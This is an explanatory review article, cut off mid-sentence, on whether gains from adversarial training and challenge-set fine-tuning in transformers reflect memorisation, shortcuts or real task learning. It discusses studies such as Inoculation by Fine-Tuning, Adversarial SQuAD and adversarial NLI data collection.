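# Memorisation and task learning in fine-tuned transformers: what gains from adversarial training show, and how to test them

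## What memorising and learning the task mean, and why accuracy cannot tell them apart

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or patches of an image) and computes a representation of each token from the others. Developers usually train one in two stages. They first pretrain it on a very large body of unlabelled data, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of labelled examples of one task, such as deciding whether a review is favourable. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, pretrained a transformer on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, mainly by hiding 15% of the tokens and training the network to predict them. For each task they then added one output layer and adjusted all the parameters together, typically in three passes over the labelled examples. The smaller of their two models has 110 million parameters,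 and one of their tasks has only 2,500 training examples, so the model has more than enough parameters to store those examples.

Fine-tuned models often do well on ordinary test questions and badly on questions chosen to make them fail. A common remedy is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on inputs chosen because it gets them wrong. Scores on such inputs often rise afterwards, but the rise alone does not establish why, because a model can reach a right answer from a memorised example, from a pattern that happens to hold in one data set, or from the rule that actually determines the answer.

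### The two kinds of adversarial training

Perturbation training leaves the choice of inputs to an algorithm. At each training step the algorithm searches for the small change to an input that raises the model's error most, and the model then trains on the changed input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as one formula:

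$$\min_{\theta}\;\underset{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}{\mathbb{E}}\;\Bigl[\,\max_{\delta\in \mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Bigr]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution these pairs come from. The model's parameters are $\theta$. The change to the input is $\delta$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes, such as all those that move no pixel by more than a small fixed amount. The loss $L$ grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs.

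The inner maximisation is a search for the permissible change to one input that raises the loss most, with the model held fixed. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce the average of these worst-case losses. Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent for the search. They compute the direction in which a small move of the input raises the loss, take a step that way, move the input back into $\mathcal{S}$ if it has left, and repeat. The search has to start again after every update of $\theta$ because the model has changed.

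Swapping one word for another in a text can change the right answer, so in *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) instead added a perturbation of limited size to the word embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. This raised the smaller BERT model's overall score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks with ordinary inputs, from 78.3 to 79.4. In earlier work on image classifiers, adversarial training had lowered accuracy on ordinary images by up to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled pictures.

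Adversarial data is a fixed set of difficult examples, written by people or generated from templates, that developers add to the training data. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes such a set for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. Annotators wrote the examples in three rounds, against a model that was harder to fool each time. A network can memorise a fixed set example by example, whereas perturbation training keeps changing the perturbation applied to each input, although the underlying inputs and their labels stay the same.

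### Three explanations of a gain

A higher score is due to memorisation if the model's right answers depend on the test examples, or near copies of them, having been in the training data. It is due to a shortcut if the model has learned a rule that works on this data set because of how the set was built, but fails elsewhere. It is due to learning the task's structure if the model has come closer to the rule that determines the right answer for every valid input, including kinds of input absent from training.

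Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) sort a network's decision rules along the same lines in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, and illustrate them with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily classified new pictures made in the same way, but did no better than guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned their positions. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars) all give the right answer on the training pictures and on new ones made in the same way, so no test on such pictures can show which of them the network uses.

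The same limit applies to the held-out examples that developers normally use to check a fine-tuned model. Held-out examples from the same source as the training data expose memorisation, because the model has never seen them and has no stored answers for them. A model can still answer them correctly with a shortcut, because the template or annotators that put a giveaway into the training examples also put it into the held-out ones. To distinguish a shortcut from task structure, an experimenter needs examples from a different source, in which the giveaway no longer correlates with the right answer.

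This assumes that the experimenter knows the right rule. Geirhos and colleagues concede that people usually cannot write down the intended solution to a complex problem, which is why they turn to machine learning. Logic puzzles and arithmetic are convenient because their rules are fully known.

### Memorisation of a single example

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave memorisation a definition that an experimenter can apply to one example at a time. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $S$ the training set, and $S^{\setminus i}$ the same set without example $i$, whose input is $x_i$ and whose label is $y_i$. Then

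$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

where $h$ is a model that comes out of training. The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the starting values of new parameters.

Suppose an experimenter fine-tunes a model ten times with the example in the training set, and nine of the ten models answer it correctly. She fine-tunes ten more times without the example, and three get it right. The score is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Feldman treats a label as memorised when the score exceeds some fixed value such as 0.5, so this label counts as memorised.

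The score measures how much the model's right answer on an example depends on training on that example. If the model has stored a trace of the example but could also answer it by rule, the score is close to zero. Near copies are a bigger problem. If a template has produced both "The soup was not good" and "The stew was not good", removing one leaves the other in training, so both can score low even if the model only looks up the closest stored sentence. With template data, it is safer to remove all the sentences from a template together.

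Feldman points out that the score, averaged over the training set, equals in expectation the gap between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on new examples from the same source, because an example left out of the training set is equivalent to a new example from that source. This equality is the formal reason why held-out examples from the same source can be used to detect memorisation.

Retraining a model for every example is rarely practical. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimate that doing so for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. They instead trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data, and scored each example by comparing the models trained on it with those that were not. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared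 with 2.6 for removing a random selection of the same size. Researchers who work with logic puzzles use a score that takes less computation, based on small changes to each puzzle.

Memorised examples can thus help with new ones. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet in which a memorised training picture clearly raised accuracy on a test picture, usually a visibly similar one. These test pictures make up only 2.9% of the test set, but they show that memorisation can contribute to held-out accuracy.

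Other researchers use the word differently. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found inconsistent and sometimes contradictory definitions, and works that use "memorization" for any fitting of the training data. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) mostly uses it for word-for-word reproduction of training text. *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested for reproduction, including paraphrase, by giving fine-tuned models the beginnings of training texts and running a plagiarism detector on the continuations. The rate was 22.3% after fine-tuning for summarisation. After fine-tuning for sentiment classification it was 0.8%, practically the same as before. A classifier that reproduces no training text may still have memorised many labels in Feldman's sense, which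 is the kind of memorisation that matters for gains in accuracy.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a model sorts restaurant reviews into favourable and unfavourable, with 92% accuracy on ordinary reviews. A developer writes a template for sentences such as "The soup was not good" and "The waiter was not rude", and the model gets 50% of them right. The developer then fine-tunes the model on 1,000 of these sentences, tests it on the same 1,000, and finds that accuracy has risen to 90%.

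If the model has memorised the sentences, it has stored the label for each one. A likely shortcut is to reverse the adjective's meaning whenever "not" appears anywhere in the sentence. The task itself requires working out what a negation applies to, however it is worded. To tell these apart, the developer writes a second template that negates without "not" ("The soup was hardly good", "Nobody could call the waiter rude"). Before fine-tuning, the model was right on half of these sentences too.

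| Test items | Before | If memorisation | If shortcut | If task structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 training sentences | 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| New sentences, same template | 50% | about 50% | about 90% | about 90% |
| Sentences from the second template | 50% | about 50% | about 50% | well above 50% |
| Ordinary reviews | 92% | about 92% | 92% or lower | 92% or higher |

Accuracy on the training sentences cannot show whether a model has memorised them, learned the shortcut or learned the task structure. Networks can fit even random labels, so 90% accuracy on those sentences is no evidence that the model has learned any rule. Testing on new sentences from the same template distinguishes memorisation from the other two, and testing on the second template then distinguishes the shortcut from task structure. Accuracy on ordinary reviews is weaker evidence. A model using the shortcut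 would label "Good food, and not expensive" as unfavourable, but how much this lowers its accuracy depends on how often customers write that way.

A low score on the second template could mean that the model never properly learned the word "hardly", which would be a gap in vocabulary rather than a sign of a shortcut. A high score rules out only the shortcuts that this template breaks. A model that reverses the adjective's meaning whenever it sees a word from a longer list of negatives would pass but still fail on "Not only was the soup good, it was cheap".

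In perturbation training, the search algorithm takes the place of the template. If the model has memorised, it should withstand only attacks on training inputs. If it has learned a shortcut, it should also withstand attacks on new inputs, as long as the attacker uses the same kind of search. If it has learned task structure, it should also withstand a new attack searched for after training ended.

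Real results tend to show signs of both memorising and learning the task. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia passages, either with a bonus for fooling a model or with no model involved. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on 11,300 questions that had fooled BERT. This model answered 49.2% of new questions of that kind exactly right, against 42.9% for a RoBERTa fine-tuned on as many ordinary questions. Because the test questions were new, memorising the training questions cannot fully explain the gain. The adversarially trained model also did better on three older adversarial sets, by 6 to 9 points. But it did worse on new ordinary questions, 67.9% against 74.4%, and adversarially trained models usually did worse on 12 question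 sets from other domains.

The model had evidently learned something that adversarial questions share and ordinary ones lack. It could be a shortcut, but it could also be a real skill of narrow use, since the adversarial questions required numerical reasoning more often. The drop in performance on ordinary questions also does not appear in every study. In *Beat the AI* (2020), training on adversarially written questions carried over to ordinary questions about as well as training on SQuAD, a standard question-answering dataset.

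Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that one round of adversarial writing was too little. They collected 20 rounds of inference examples on ten passages, updating the model after each round, and tested on nearly 1,000 examples that researchers had written without trying to fool a model. Ordinary data gave better models over the first four rounds, but after 20 rounds the models trained on adversarial data made 26% fewer errors than those trained on ordinary data. Because the crowdworkers who wrote the training data did not write the test examples, this gain is evidence against the models relying on a shortcut tied to the crowdworkers' habits. But the test used the same ten passages as the training, so familiarity with them may have contributed to the scores.

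### Why the three can hold together

The columns of the table describe pure cases, but one model can store some items, use a shortcut on others and apply the rule to the rest. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) draws an everyday parallel with English verbs, where a language model can apply the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" but must still store "went".

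The experiments in *To grok or not to grok* (2023) deliberately produced networks that both memorised examples and learned the task. The experimenters trained networks on small algorithmic tasks with some of the training examples mislabelled. Sufficiently large networks memorised the wrong labels and still answered new examples almost perfectly. The experimenters could identify the neurons responsible for the memorising, and when they removed those neurons, the network answered the correctly labelled examples perfectly. When they penalised large parameters during training, the networks gave the true labels even for the mislabelled examples. How much a network memorises therefore depends on the training settings as well as the data.

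Memorisation and task learning are harder to separate outside such clean tasks. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that memorisation and generalisation emerge at roughly the same time in early pretraining and depend on each other. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes the boundary between them as gradual and notes that either process can often explain the same behaviour.

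It is therefore useful to ask how much of a gain each explanation accounts for. Suppose the invented review model, after fine-tuning, scores 90% on its training sentences, 80% on new sentences from the same template and 60% on the second template. Of the 40 points gained, 10 are lost on new sentences and are due to memorisation. Another 20 are lost on the second template, which lacks the word "not", and are probably due to the shortcut. The remaining 10 are kept on the second template and may reflect task structure. This subtraction assumes that the sets are equally hard apart from the feature under test, and it underestimates memorisation if the new sentences closely resemble stored ones.

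## Fine-tuning on challenge sets in language inference and reading comprehension

Researchers have run experiments much like the invented one on restaurant reviews, mostly with two tasks. In natural language inference, the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair "entailment", "contradiction" or, if the premise leaves the hypothesis open, "neutral". In reading comprehension, it reads a passage and a question and picks out the words in the passage that answer the question. A challenge set is a test set built to expose one particular weakness. A model that fails on one may be unable to learn the skill it tests, or its training data may have contained too few examples of that skill.

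### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell these two causes apart. They first test a model, trained on an ordinary data set, on held-out ordinary examples and on the challenge set. The difference between the two scores is the performance gap. They then train the model further on at most 1,000 challenge examples, stopping once accuracy on a separate set of ordinary examples has not improved for five passes, and repeat both tests, using challenge examples that the model has not trained on.

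The method has three clear outcomes. If the gap closes and the ordinary score stays the same, Liu and colleagues conclude that the original training data lacked variety. If neither score changes, they conclude that the model itself cannot adapt. If the ordinary score falls, whatever happens to the challenge score, the challenge set must contradict the ordinary data, perhaps because it has a different mix of labels or its own cues that reveal the answer.

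If fine-tuning closes the gap, that is evidence against memorisation, as long as the test examples are not near copies of the training examples. The model could still have learned a shortcut, because the training and test examples come from the same template.

Most of the models in this experiment were not transformers. For language inference, Liu and colleagues used ESIM, which uses a recurrent network (one that processes words in order), and the simpler decomposable attention model, which compares the words of the two sentences directly. For reading comprehension, they used BiDAF, which is also recurrent, and QANet, which is the closest to a transformer because it uses self-attention, although it also uses convolutions. None of the four had pretraining like BERT's.

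They tried six challenge sets. Naik and colleagues built five of them in 2018, mainly by altering pairs from MultiNLI, a large collection of inference examples from many kinds of text. The sixth, Adversarial SQuAD, is a reading-comprehension set by Jia and Liang from 2017.

| Challenge set | What is different about its examples | Challenge score after fine-tuning | Ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|
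| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | ESIM closes over 90% of the gap with 100 examples | Holds |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | ESIM closes over 90% of the gap with 100 examples | Holds |
| Spelling errors | Misspelled words | Barely improves | Holds |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Barely improves | Holds |
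| Numerical reasoning | Sentences about quantities | ESIM closes the whole gap with 100 examples, decomposable attention with 750 | Falls substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence at the end of the passage | BiDAF closes over 60% of the gap with 400 examples | Falls by 7% |

A hundred examples, less than 0.03% of the number in the MultiNLI training set, were enough for the word overlap and negation sets. This suggests that what the models had been missing on these sets was easy to learn. The added phrases do not change the meaning of a sentence, but they change how many words the two sentences share, or add a "not", which models tend to associate with contradiction. After fine-tuning, the phrases no longer misled ESIM.

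ESIM did not necessarily learn how negation works. Every example in the negation set contains the words "and false is not true", so a model that has learned to disregard them scores as well as one that understands what "not" applies to. Liu and colleagues claim only that the original training data had a gap that was easy to fill.

ESIM still failed on spelling errors with an added component that reads words letter by letter, so the lack of a representation for misspelled words does not fully explain the failure. The result on length mismatch is weaker evidence, because ESIM had initially scored only 2.5% lower on that set.

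Experiments on transformers have produced similarly ambiguous recoveries. Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, tested ELECTRA-small, a transformer with BERT's architecture. An algorithm had found single words, such as "nobody" and "cats", that misled ESIM when placed in front of the hypothesis. These trigger words also misled ELECTRA, whose accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 90.2% to 25.8%. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, half of them with a trigger, raised it back to 90.1% and lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs by less than two points. But the test triggers came from the same search as the training triggers and appeared in the same place, so ELECTRA may only have learned to ignore the first word of the hypothesis.

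Accuracy recovered much less when Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, searched for new triggers after each round of training. Their sentiment classifier's accuracy rose from 12% to 48% on film reviews with a trigger, compared with about 90% on reviews without one. The task and model differ from Verma and Agarwal's, so the comparison is only suggestive. They also used a small classifier rather than a current large language model.

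### Three rules that solve a test of numerical reasoning

ESIM made much of its progress on numerical reasoning with only 50 examples. Liu and colleagues thought it unlikely that a model could learn arithmetic from so few, and examined how the set was constructed. It contains 7,596 pairs, 2,532 for each label, so guessing gives 33%. They found three rules that label most of the pairs correctly without using a single number:

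1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This applies to 1,235 pairs and is right for all of them.
2. If the hypothesis contains one of the two phrases, answer "neutral". This applies to 2,664 pairs and is right for 2,532.
3. If only the premise contains one of the phrases, answer "entailment". This applies to the remaining 3,697 pairs and is right for 2,466.

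Together the rules label 6,233 pairs correctly, or 82%. They mislabel pairs that a model able to reason about quantities would get right. In one example from the set, the premise is that Tim has 350 pounds of cement, and the hypothesis is that he has less than 750. The hypothesis follows because 350 is less than 750, but the second rule labels the pair "neutral".

A model could use these rules to score above 80% without comparing quantities. That alone doesn't establish that ESIM did so, but the fall in its score on ordinary sentences makes it likely. In ordinary text, a hypothesis containing "more than" can have any of the three labels, so a model that had learned the second rule would start to make mistakes there. Learning to compare numbers should not make it worse on ordinary sentences.

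A fall in the ordinary score can also have less interesting causes. Liu and colleagues warn that if nearly all challenge examples have the same label, the model will learn to give that label to everything. Every pair in Naik and colleagues' antonym set, for example, is a contradiction. Another possible cause is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. For each number of examples, Liu and colleagues tried several learning rates and reported the one with the best challenge score. A lower learning rate might have reduced the ordinary score less.

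### The last sentence in Adversarial SQuAD

Adversarial SQuAD takes a passage from SQuAD and adds a distractor, a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. One passage describes the quarterback John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The question is which quarterback was 38 in that game. The distractor is about a quarterback, Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A model that selects the sentence most similar to the question may answer "Jeff Dean".

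The distractor always comes at the end of the passage. According to Liu and colleagues, Jia and Liang had already found that models trained on the set could overcome the distractors by ignoring the last sentence. This shortcut would explain why BiDAF and QANet lost accuracy on ordinary SQuAD passages, where the last sentence may contain the answer.

Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tested this explanation with ELECTRA-small. They made a second version of Adversarial SQuAD with the sentences of each passage, including the distractor, in random order. A model that had learned to recognise distractors by their content should keep its gain on this version, while one that had only learned to ignore the last sentence should lose most of it. They measured F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct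 one.

| Test set (F1) | Before fine-tuning | After 700 random challenge examples | After 500 "ambiguous" challenge examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 86.3 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | 71.0 | 81.3 | 83.4 |
| Adversarial SQuAD, sentences shuffled | 69.1 | 73.9 | 76.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions from other sources) | 49.8 | 48.0 | 46.9 |

Fine-tuning on 700 random examples raised the model's score by 10.3 points on Adversarial SQuAD but by only 4.9 on the shuffled version. Shuffling alone cannot explain the difference, because it lowered the score by only 2 points before fine-tuning and by more than 7 afterwards. About half the gain therefore depended on the order of the sentences, as one would expect if the model had partly learned to ignore the last sentence.

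The other half could reflect better reading, but it could also reflect stored answers, because the shuffled version contains the same questions as the original. Chen and Tanrikulu say they drew the training examples from the challenge set, but they do not say whether they removed those examples before the test.

The last column of the table shows their proposed improvement. They trained the model on the challenge set for five passes, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the 500 questions where its performance varied most between passes. They conclude that this reduces the reliance on position, but the reduction is modest, since 7.0 of the 12.4 points gained remain after shuffling, compared with 4.9 of 10.3. In both cases the model became slightly worse on TriviaQA, so neither gain carried over to questions from a different source.

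### Training and test sets that differ in one respect

Chen and Tanrikulu changed only the position of the distractor in the challenge set. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) had already developed a general method for making such controlled changes in *Diversify Your Datasets*. They built challenge examples from templates so that the training and test sets would differ in only one chosen respect. They used the smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI.

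A test of numerical reasoning was built from MultiNLI sentences that contained a number, with at least four spans in each replaced by empty slots. Crowdworkers filled the slots, and a program combined their answers into hundreds of premises per template. The program then generated hypotheses by changing the number and using "more than", "less than" or neither. For example, the premise that a marriage lasted more than 7 years entails that it lasted more than 2, contradicts the claim that it lasted less than 5, and is neutral on whether it lasted 8.

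Rozen and colleagues began with an ordinary inoculation experiment. BERT labelled 39.8% of the number examples correctly before any further training. After 10,000 training examples it did well on new templates, and after 100,000 it was almost perfect, though its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by up to 6.5%. The rise in the challenge score alone would suggest that BERT can learn to compare numbers and that MultiNLI had not taught it to.

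They then trained BERT only on examples with numbers from 30 to 49. The test examples used the same templates with different words in the slots, and numbers from 30 to 49, 60 to 79 or 200 to 299. Accuracy became high for the training range, but for the other two ranges it was still below 70% after 20,000 examples and appeared to have stopped rising. Numbers from 1,000 to 9,999 gave much the same result.

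The task is the same across the ranges. Anyone who knows that "more than 41" implies "more than 35" can apply the same reasoning to 71 and 65. Rozen and colleagues suggest that BERT mostly memorised which number is larger in particular pairs.

Counting the possible comparisons makes this plausible. The twenty numbers from 30 to 49 form 400 ordered pairs. Each number can come with "more than", "less than" or neither, which gives nine combinations per pair and 3,600 possible comparisons. If the program draws them evenly, 20,000 training examples contain each comparison five or six times on average. A test sentence in the same range may be new, but BERT has almost certainly seen its comparison before, so the problem of near copies arises here too.

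BERT may instead have learned roughly how large each of the twenty numbers is, which would explain the results equally well. It could then compare any two of them, including pairs it had never seen, but would still fail on 65 and 71, whose sizes it had not learned. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by leaving some pairs within the range out of training and testing BERT on them, which Rozen and colleagues did not do. Under either explanation, BERT had not learned to compare numbers in general.

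Some examples can be solved without comparing the size of numbers, because a premise and hypothesis that give different exact numbers contradict each other whichever is larger. Scores of up to 70% outside the range therefore do not show a partial grasp of number size either. The finding also comes from a small 2018 model, so it shows how a high held-out score can mislead but does not establish that a current language model would fail in the same way.

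For their second test, Rozen and colleagues used dative alternation, the equivalence of sentences such as "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". The program made an entailed hypothesis by switching to the other construction or leaving out the recipient. It made a contradictory one by leaving out the thing given. For example, a premise that allies had promised to lend Italy some land became a hypothesis that they had promised to lend Italy itself. Before fine-tuning, BERT labelled nearly every pair an entailment, probably because the sentences share almost all their words. It was right on 99.9% of the entailed pairs and 2.3% of the contradictory ones. With 4,000 training examples, its accuracy on the contradictory pairs rose to 90%.

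This time BERT did about as well when the test sentences used a different main verb from the training sentences as when they used the same one. A change in sentence structure mattered more. BERT handled short, simple sentences well whatever it had trained on, but it handled long sentences with deeply embedded verbs better after training on complex sentences than after training on simple ones.

Numerical reasoning showed the opposite pattern. After 3,000 examples, changing sentence complexity made a difference of at most 3.2%, while changing the numbers severely reduced performance. Sentence complexity probably mattered little because comparing two numbers depends on a few neighbouring words, whereas rearranging a dative sentence requires a model to tell where each phrase begins and ends. A single test on "different" examples would have missed this contrast, since the same model can pass or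 fail depending on what the experimenter varies.

The transfer to new verbs is evidence that BERT had learned more than facts about particular words, but it does not rule out every shortcut. The same edit produced all the contradictory hypotheses, leaving a recipient directly after the verb with nothing following it. A model could learn to spot that pattern, which is the same for "lend", "bake" and "send", without relating the two constructions.

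### Altered versions of training pairs

Fine-tuning on altered examples can also bring out what a model has stored from its earlier training. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) studied inference from tables, where the premise is a Wikipedia infobox. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on this task and then altered the hypotheses. For instance, changing an album's stated length from 46 to 56 minutes turns an entailed hypothesis into a contradicted one. Other alterations leave the correct label unchanged.

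They altered pairs from the training set as well as from the test set, and measured accuracy on both before and after further fine-tuning on 100 altered examples. All the pairs in this comparison are entailments or contradictions.

| Pairs | Before | After 100 altered examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs, original | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| Training pairs, altered so that the label changes | 53.9% | 79.3% |
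| Test pairs, original | 68.9% | 68.1% |
| Test pairs, altered so that the label stays the same | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Test pairs, altered so that the label changes | 51.5% | 57.9% |

Accuracy on pairs whose label the alteration had changed rose by 25 points for the training set and by 6 for the test set. Both sets were altered in the same way, so a better understanding of tables should have helped about equally on each. Most of the gain on the training pairs must therefore depend on the model having already trained on the originals. The 100 altered examples added in fine-tuning are too few to explain it alone, since Gupta and colleagues had more than 4,000 altered training pairs. Using 200 or 300 instead of 100 made almost no difference.

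Even the 6-point gain on test pairs may overstate what the model learned, because its accuracy fell by nearly 4 points on pairs whose label the alteration did not change. Part of the gain may come from the model shifting its answers in one direction rather than making better use of the tables.

The model's accuracy on the complete ordinary test set also fell, from 74.9% to 67.4%, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that inoculation degraded its overall performance. On entailments and contradictions alone, accuracy fell by less than one point in the table, so most of the loss was probably on neutral pairs. None of the altered examples had that label, so the model may have learned to use it less often. This is a milder form of the imbalance that Liu and colleagues warned about.

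### Adversarial data written by people

Templates make it easy to control what changes, but they also introduce regularities that a model can exploit. People who write examples freely produce more variety. The two most careful comparisons of adversarial and ordinary writing reached different conclusions, partly because of how they were designed.

In the randomised experiment by Kaushik and colleagues, 741 crowdworkers wrote questions about the same 10,000 passages. Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets from these questions: ordinary questions, questions that had fooled BERT, and a random sample of all the questions written to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded. All three sets had the same number of questions for each passage, so differences in the results cannot come from the amount of data or the choice of passages.

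RoBERTa's results show what the set of randomly drawn adversarial questions adds. The figures are percentages of questions answered exactly right.

| Test questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a random draw of adversarial questions | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions that fooled BERT | 49.2 | 48.0 | 42.9 |
| Older adversarial questions, written against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
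| New ordinary questions | 67.9 | 72.5 | 74.4 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| SearchQA (web search results) | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |
| DROP (numerical and similar reasoning) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |

Training on the random draw kept nearly all of the gain on adversarial questions and avoided much of the loss elsewhere. On SQuAD, for example, the loss shrank from 6.4 points to 1.0. The gain seems to come from people trying to write hard questions, and much of the loss seems to come from discarding the questions that BERT could answer.

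Discarding the questions BERT answered correctly changes the mix. In the development set, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 in the random draw and only 50 of those that had fooled BERT. BERT was presumably good at dates, so a model trained only on its failures was trained on few questions about them. Selection may also have concentrated errors in the answer key, since a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

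The clearest gain on questions from another source was on DROP, whose questions often require counting or arithmetic. RoBERTa scored 10 to 14 points higher on it after adversarial training. In samples of 100 questions from each training set, 18 from the random draw required numerical reasoning, compared with 11 of those that had fooled BERT and 7 of the ordinary ones. RoBERTa's DROP scores after training on each set rank in the same order, which suggests that it had learned a useful skill.

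Two other results count against this simple explanation. BERT did no better on DROP after the same adversarial training. And when crowdworkers wrote questions to fool the larger version of ELECTRA, numerical questions were no more common than in the ordinary set, yet RoBERTa trained on a random sample of these adversarial questions still beat RoBERTa trained on ordinary questions by about 7 points on DROP. DROP's own questions were also collected adversarially, so the gain may reflect something that adversarial questions have in common rather than arithmetic.

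Wallace and colleagues collected inference examples over 20 rounds and found a clear advantage for adversarial writing. They too had three groups of writers: one with no model, one with a fixed model, and one with a model retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses about the same ten passages. At least three other workers checked every label, which left around 7,000 hypotheses per group. After the last round, the writers with the retrained model had produced the best training data, followed by those with the fixed model and then those with no model. All the differences were statistically significant. The best model reached 84.4% on the researchers' own test examples, compared with 93.2% for people.

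The adversarial examples were more varied, and their labels were harder to guess from the hypothesis alone. A model that saw only the hypotheses guessed the label correctly in 75.4% of the ordinary examples, but in 69.7% of those written against the retrained model. The adversarial data also helped ALBERT, another relative of BERT, which was not used to collect it. ALBERT reached 85.8% when fine-tuned on the adversarial data and 83.1% when fine-tuned on the ordinary data, so the advantage does not come only from correcting RoBERTa's particular mistakes.

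The improvement, however, was limited to the ten passages. Wallace and colleagues also tested their models on the part of MultiNLI drawn from genres absent from its training data, and on HANS, a challenge set for models that rely on shared words to predict entailment. On both, all three kinds of training data gave about the same accuracy, which was no better than before the 20 rounds.

This makes it doubtful that the models had improved at inference in general. By the end they had trained on about 700 statements per passage, and many of the test statements concern the same facts. For example, one of the ordinary training statements correctly names Michael Faraday's mother as Margaret, and a test statement gives that name, with a surname, to his wife. A model that has seen more varied statements about Faraday's family is better prepared for such a question even if its reasoning has not improved.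 It would be relying on partly memorised knowledge of the passages, which is of no use on a new text.

The two experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest when compared under similar conditions. Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of data, and ordinary writing was also the better choice in the first four rounds of Wallace and colleagues' longer experiment. On tests from other sources, Kaushik and colleagues found losses where Wallace and colleagues saw no change, but the two groups started from different points. Wallace and colleagues began with a RoBERTa model already trained on three large inference sets, whereas Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned only on 11,300 new questions.

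Adding 23,100 questions from an existing data set eliminated the disadvantage of the randomly drawn adversarial questions on several tests. On the biomedical questions of BioASQ, RoBERTa then scored 45.7% with the adversarial questions and 43.1% with the ordinary ones. On SearchQA, it still scored more than 5 points lower with the adversarial questions.

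## Adversarial training on images: random labels and robust overfitting

Perturbation training keeps changing a model's inputs, which might leave the model little to memorise. Most experiments that test this use pictures, because an algorithm can change pixels slightly without changing the right answer. The main ones used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a picture, rather than transformers.

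### Labels that carry no information

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the training labels in CIFAR-10 with labels drawn at random. The dataset has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. No rule connects the pictures to random labels, so a network can only get the training labels right by memorising them. A network with 1.6 million parameters learned all the random labels and got 9.78% of the test pictures right, about as many as guessing would. The same network got 85.75% right when it trained on the true labels.

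The test shows what a network can do, not what it does when the labels are true. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise notes that the result does not imply that deep networks cannot generalise. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on random labels and then on new images. The earlier training helped in some settings and did harm in others. Where it helped, the networks must have learned something about the images themselves.

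### Perturbation training with random labels

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) combined random labels with perturbation training on CIFAR-10, using a wide residual network (a large convolutional network) with 28 layers. For each picture, the attack took ten steps of projected gradient descent and could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255.

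They compared standard perturbation training, which minimises the worst-case loss, with a variant called TRADES. In the notation used earlier, TRADES minimises

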